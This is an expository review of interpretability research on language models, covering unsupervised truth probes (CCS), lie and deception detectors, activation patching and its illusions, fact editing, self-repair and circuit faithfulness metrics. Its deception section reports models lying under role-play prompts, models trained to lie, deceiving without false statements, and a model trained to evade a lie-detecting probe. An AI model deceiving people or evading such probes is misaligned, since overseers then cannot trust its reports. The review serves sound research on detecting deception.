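Researchers can label grammar with known right answers, but they have no such labels for a language model's knowledge. The most interesting cases are those where people don't know the answer or where the model's output contradicts its knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

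CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It records the model's activations on both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

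[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its second term is 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate.

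Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests CCS found something other than what the model was about to output, though the wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

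### Other features that fit the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in the same way. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives two probabilities that always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear.

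Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS training finds. They asked the language model Chinchilla about film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels predicted the sentiment well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer.

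In a subtler experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the final question. Earlier examples showed only that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, while the probes did relatively well on other topics. Two simpler methods without labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, mostly gave the right answer here, although they had failed with Banana and Shed. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a probe that seems to follow Alice's stated opinion may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches an earlier one.

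Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting anything. They ran CCS on plain statements and their negations in Meta's LLaMA 30B. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe gave the statements an average of 0.97 and their negations 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, CCS assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after that step, which may not be true.

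More consistency conditions might rule out some features other than the model's knowledge. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" also obeys the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few truth-like features would remain, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

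Labels alone don't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects. At the last layer, the probes scored 83% on scientific facts but 41% on negated ones. After further training that included the original facts and negated statements about companies, they still scored only 53% on the negated facts.

### Probes for lies and deception

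Most of the recent lie detectors are probes trained on labelled examples. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several, including one trained on true statements placed after instructions to be honest or dishonest, and one trained on stories whose characters had a reason to lie or tell the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested these and other probes on models playing characters, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, who deny basic facts.

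They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the ranking is backwards. In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second, both followed the character prompt. The third used simple questions with a formatting rule that the right answer broke and the wrong answer obeyed. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

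| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Right answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

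The scores in the last column suggest that many probes had partly learned to detect obedience. In ordinary training data, a model that lies often also breaks an instruction, so lying and disobedience are hard to tell apart. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on examples that separate them, so its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because its training data did not include them. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on this and two similar tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

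### Whether the labels track an intent to deceive

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer in the role of a flat-earther as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The rule is clear, but a model playing a role may not be trying to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the earlier paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

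Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than a strategy. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any view about what its owner believes. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the situation, for instance by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the dog adapts. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also be acting by reflex, without any view about what Alice believes.

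Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, a secret service agent must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they were likely to receive such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered no. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have made the artificiality obvious, so they also asked Gemini a less leading one, what job the prompt's author probably had. Gemini often answered that the author was an AI safety researcher.

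A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but with the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

One response is to target lies instead of deception. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Labelling replies this way requires no judgement about strategy, but it still assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. It also leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of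 the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive without stating anything false.

Another response is to train models to lie and check what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and looked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning. Among 31 other models that lied because of a prompt, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained liars, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were visible there. Smith and colleagues had warned that researchers can't use labels taken from written reasoning to tell whether a detector catches deception that a model never writes down.

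### What a correlation is good for

A probe can be a useful detector even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. For example, a researcher might claim that a probe's score ranks true answers above false ones 94% of the time on a particular model and set of prompts. This is a claim about decodability, and testing on new examples of the same kind is enough to support it. Ravichander and colleagues also accept that probes reveal what information is available for later tasks.

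Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a lie, and that a probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 + 999 = 1,089 conversations, and only about 8% of them contain a lie. A single flag is therefore far too weak to establish that a model lied. But a reviewer who reads the flagged conversations finds 90 of the 100 lies while reading about 1% of the total. Similarly, according to the summary of *Did you lie?* on the forum LessWrong, current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying, but may still help as part of a broader toolkit.

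However, the correlation has to hold in the settings where people use the probe. A probe that mostly detects disobedience will miss lies that the prompt instructs the model to tell. Models can also learn to evade a probe, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to do so. It recommends using activation readings alongside other checks in an audit.

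## Interventions that change behaviour for the wrong reason

A probe can't show that a model uses the information it finds, so researchers also intervene. They change part of a network's internal state, see the output change and conclude that the model uses that part to produce the behaviour. The conclusion follows only if several other things are true:

- The altered state is one the model could reach on a real input.
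- The change takes effect through the route that normally produces the behaviour, and doesn't switch on a route that is normally silent.
- The change carries only the property in question and not, say, the whole context of another prompt.
- Later components don't compensate for the change.
- The score reflects the behaviour that the claim is about.

Papers rarely state such premises, as Lin and Liu complain, and critics have found cases in which each of them fails.

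### States that no input produces

Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which may push the network far outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even an ordinary patch can do this. Suppose that a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, and that two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Patching the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Each coordinate's value occurs naturally, but the two never occur together. Grant and colleagues also measured three popular kinds of intervention on real language models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and found that all three moved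 the activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later layers. It becomes misleading if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, feeding three hidden units. The network outputs "class A" if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. One unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so this unit outputs zero on all of them.

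To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network answers A. The patch therefore works entirely through a unit that no genuine A input activates. On the second B state, the same patch works through a unit that genuine A inputs do use. One experiment can mix both kinds of success, and a researcher can't tell them apart from the outputs alone.

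### Deriving the subspace illusion

Patching a whole head or layer is crude if a concept is spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses optimisation to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect. For a direction v of length 1, a patch from an activation h′ into an activation h gives

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

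Subspace activation patching replaces the component of a model's activation along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Now patch from an input x′ along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

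1. The components along v are v·h = x/√2 and v·h′ = x′/√2.
2. Their difference times v is ((x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, 0).
3. The patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).
4. The output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. But h₃, the only unit that normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

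Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but is zero on every input. Patching either one alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal between them does change the output, because it adds half of the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to h₂. More generally, if the patch direction v makes an angle α with h₁, the change in h₂ is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°.

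Transformers have many directions that make this possible. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task. GPT-2 small chooses the right name using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) write this signal, and the name mover heads read it in later layers. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for them. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream just after them, then tested both on new names and sentence patterns. They measured how much of the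 logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
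| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activations of all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but replacing them along just one direction removed almost half of its preference for that name. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, although "connected" there means only that the three main name mover heads can read it.

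Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on a layer of neurons with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on the layer's position than on what it has learned. They expect to find one in any layer of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

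A similar result held for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Replacing the activation along one direction with its value from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the patch used only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, and patching all the neurons in the layer had little effect.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

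Geiger and several colleagues who work on DAS rejected the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024). They write that the supposed illusions "are simply discoveries about distributed representations".

They mainly argue that the test for an illusion also flags directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, h₃ clearly carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to the output weights, and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

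That figure comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, when the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the connected part gives the full 5. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The test is still uninformative, because the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same connected part after rescaling and so passes as well. The network outputs a single number, so it has only one connected direction, and the test can't distinguish good patches from bad ones. In GPT-2, 768 dimensions are connected, so the test can at least give different results for different directions.

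Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that if the toy network's coordinates are rotated, the suspect direction becomes the unit that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. Which direction is genuine therefore depends on whether one treats h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the network's real units. Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer one description over the other, since a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways.

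Makelov and colleagues reply that the boundaries between components are meaningful in real transformers, because attention heads and neurons tend to do different jobs. They accept that layer 8's neurons might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and that the patch might separate them. They find this unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because the signals would have to cancel almost perfectly in layer after layer.

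The two sides also interpret the table differently. Wu and colleagues consider switching 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in their earlier work on another model. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. The arithmetic is right, but GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference on this task. An average logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and halving the difference reduces that ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several usually contribute to an answer.

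Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may just return the answer from the other prompt.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the name task, patching the residual-stream direction switched 70% of answers and patching the neuron direction switched 4%. Both groups conclude that the neurons of layer 8 contribute little to the task. They disagree about whether a patch that relies on disconnected activity is a mistake or reflects how networks represent things, and about whether the logit difference or the number of switched answers is the better score. Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, preferably in the residual stream and with further checks on what the direction does.

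### How often a patch takes a hidden route

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) created cases with a known answer by planting hidden routes in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed later activations out of their usual range. Switching the routes off showed whether a successful patch had depended on them.

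DAS readily used the planted routes on a task that involved choosing "he" or "she". The three kinds of route that were easiest to detect supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of successful patches. On a grammar task that involved choosing "is" or "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen had tuned the routes to have a strong effect, so these figures show that an optimiser will exploit a shortcut if one exists, but they don't measure how often such shortcuts exist.

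Liu and Chen looked for natural shortcuts in unmodified models by holding later neurons within the ranges seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer. A patch that then lost much of its effect had relied on unusual activity. For standard patches, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes relied on it. Liu and Chen also made DAS avoid the direction it had first found and the direction along which activations varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes of this restricted search relied on unusual activity. The Pythia result supports Wu and colleagues' view that genuine signals can extend over many directions. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task relied on unusual activity.

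The low rates rule out only some hidden routes. In models with planted routes, the same check caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Grant and colleagues had added a term to DAS training that keeps patched activations close to natural ones without reducing accuracy. However, closeness at the point of the patch is a poor guide to whether the patch is sound. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted route were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen had more success penalising unusual activity in later layers. This reduced the share of DAS successes that relied on planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but the penalty failed when they barred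 DAS from the genuine signal.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Many researchers have checked whether a network stores something in a particular place by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is used to locate facts in a language model. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers the model's probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the clean activations in a few adjacent layers recovers some of that probability, and the fraction recovered is the tracing effect for those layers. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early-to-middle layers. They used this result to choose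 where to apply ROME, an editing method that changes the output weights of one layer of neurons so that the model gives a new answer.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. If an edit works best where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

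This finding calls for some caution because ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and for a second model and dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It was most predictive when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is the goal most similar to tracing itself.

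These results undermine the use of a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored where the edit was made, and the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. They don't show that tracing is wrong about which activations carry a fact on the original prompt, and Hase and colleagues still consider it informative about that. To explain the results, they suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply.

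Makelov and colleagues argue that an edit can work by activating a dormant route in a layer that never held the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activity along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit score was below 0.001. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it means that a successful edit is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

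### Ablations that the network repairs

Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, making a component that the model normally relies on look unimportant. This can happen through self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In the indirect object task, for example, backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated.

The effect also occurs when language models recall facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one layer of attention heads, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would have been a natural explanation for the redundancy.

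Some self-repair happens without a backup component. In GPT-2 small, two late heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads, called name movers, have promoted. When researchers ablate the name movers, the two late heads have less to push down, so they suppress the correct name less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures a head's share of the repair as the change in its contribution to the logit difference, divided by the total change across all later components. If, to use invented numbers, the two heads' combined contribution rises from −1.0 to −0.3 while the total rises by 1.8, their share is 0.7/1.8, or 39%, which is the share the study found. The other heads that contribute to the repair work differently.

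*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how common self-repair is by comparing each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on another text. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.8. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair at the tokens where they mattered most. Models of other sizes and families showed it too. The repair was incomplete, so ablation is still informative, but a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

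### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Researchers often combine ablation, probing and restoration to guard against the faults of each. The Qwen head for clock times described earlier passed all three tests but failed a fourth, in which Quirke moved the head's activation to another prompt. This case was part of a larger study that also covered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The questions involved arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates and clock times, with simple facts as a control.

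Quirke ablated heads one at a time and grouped the five whose removal did the most selective damage. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type, including the factual controls, the group affected its own question type much more than the others. Probes on the selected heads identified the question type with 76–93% accuracy.

Restoring a head's activation at different points in the text then showed where it affected the output. In Qwen, restoring the main arithmetic head at the answer repaired all of the damage caused by disrupting it, but restoring it over the prompt repaired only 2%. That head was therefore unlikely to encode the operation requested in the prompt. Heads whose damage could be repaired by restoring them over the prompt were better candidates.

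In the transfer test, Quirke moved a candidate head's activation from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt asking for the largest of four numbers into one asking for the smallest. If the head carries the operation, the model should now tend to pick the largest. As in the clock-time case, the change must also be larger than the change from control patches.

None of the tested heads or groups passed. For three heads and one group of five heads, from Llama and Mistral, restoration repaired 98–104% of the ablation damage, but the transfer changed the log-probability of the expected answer by 0.02 or less. For another Llama head, that log-probability fell by 0.21. Where the patch made the expected answer more likely, as with Qwen's clock times, the controls had a similar effect.

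A failed transfer is convincing only if the test can detect an operation that is present. Quirke tried the same kind of intervention with a function vector, an average activation from examples of a task that can make a model perform that task. When the prompt left the task unclear, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the vector never changed the answer. The transfer test also has to overcome this kind of explicit request.

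Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact internal state for the operation, and changing that state switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. An override is therefore possible in principle, but this one was in a toy network and changed the residual stream rather than a head. Without a matching success in a full-sized model, the failed transfers are a good reason not to claim that these heads store an operation, but they are much weaker evidence that the models have no such state.

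## Scoring a whole circuit

Quirke tested single heads and small groups of them. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually attribute a behaviour to more components, often dozens, working together. The usual test is to keep the circuit running, ablate the rest of the network and compare the result with the full model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for their indirect object circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference over many sentences, and F(C) is the average when only the circuit C works normally. C∖K is the circuit with some of its components, K, also ablated, and M∖K is the full model with only K ablated.

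- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of how the model works. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, A and B, and either is enough. Route A by itself is perfectly faithful, but it is not complete. If K is the whole of A, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still answers through B. The two routes together are complete. They also pass the minimality test, because removing a part of A makes a large difference once B has been removed, even though it makes no difference while B works.

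Researchers often turn faithfulness into a proportion, with ∅ for the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

Subtracting F(∅) matters because some ablations push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4, with the circuit and the rest of the network each contributing 2. If ablation sets the rest's contribution to an average of 0, then F(C) = 2, F(∅) = 0 and the score is 2/4, or 50%. If ablation swaps in activations from a sentence with the opposite answer, the rest contributes −2, so F(C) = 0 and F(∅) = −4. The score is still (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 50%, but the plain ratio F(C)/F(M) drops from 50% to 0%.

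The proportion can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. The proportion can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", they describe it as working like this:

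1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and signal its position. Induction heads send a similar signal by another route. They look at the word after the first "John", where previous token heads have recorded which word came before it.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
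3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The other two classes are the backup heads described earlier and the negative name movers, the two late heads that lower the score of the promoted name.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

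The circuit did worse on completeness. Checking every subset of 26 heads was not feasible, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a search that added heads one at a time to maximise the gap. The first two methods found only small gaps, but the search found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score. On minimality, they found a set K for every head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. They wrote that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

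"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. This circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but knocking out whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

The 87% also depends on more than the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the neurons intact. When they knocked out every layer of neurons after the first, the model could not do the task.

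The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

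### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect object circuit while varying three choices:

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component. Ablating an edge changes only what one particular later component receives from it.
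- **The replacement value.** This was either an average over many sentences or the activation from one other sentence, which is called resampling.
- **Token positions.** The ablation either covered every position or respected the positions that the circuit specifies.

Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these choices, the circuit, which originally scored 87%, could score above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit using edges and positions but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges at the specified positions is the test closest to their hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%.

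Even the order of the calculation affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues worry that a circuit can look faithful on average because very high and very low scores cancel out. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that this variation is largely benign, because the most extreme scores often come from how the measure is defined. One way to get an extreme score is to divide by a number close to zero. If the model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio is 10,000%, although neither difference is unusual.

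The scores of the other two circuits that Miller and colleagues retested also depended on the method. One circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, got 0% of the answers right under resampling, whereas guessing would get 33%. The replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a full circuit, so the score does not refute them.

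### Whether the scores answer the same question

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so different scores can all be correct because they measure different things. This explanation for the disagreement is also the best defence of the original work.

A circuit's score can depend on how the components outside it are replaced. Suppose a model's logit difference is s × g. The circuit computes s, which is 4 when it has identified the right name. A head outside the circuit computes g, which is 1 if the sentence calls for a name and 0 if it doesn't. Every test sentence calls for a name, so replacing the head's output with an average or with its value from another test sentence leaves g at 1, and the circuit scores 100%. Setting the head's output to zero makes g = 0, and the circuit scores 0%. The first score is right if the question is how the model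 chooses between names, and the second if the question is how it comes to produce a name at all.

Miller and colleagues found a real case in a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which leaves it intact.

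This matters for programs that search for circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced one of these, ACDC, and judged it partly by how well it recovered circuits from earlier work. On two compiled transformers, ACDC and two other search methods had not fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. That circuit was the one needed under zero ablation, but the searches had used resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues had all three methods work with edges and compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling, each method recovered it perfectly.

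On this view, the mistake is to report "87% faithful" without saying what question the number is meant to answer. The defence works well for the choice of replacement value, but less well for the choice between nodes and edges, because Miller and colleagues themselves say that a circuit specified as edges should be tested on edges. It also gives no reason to care about the question answered by using one order of averaging rather than the other.

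### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which components matter but not what they do. If someone swapped the descriptions of the duplicate token heads and the name movers, the score would still be 87%. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues also worked, published a method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) that tests the descriptions too.

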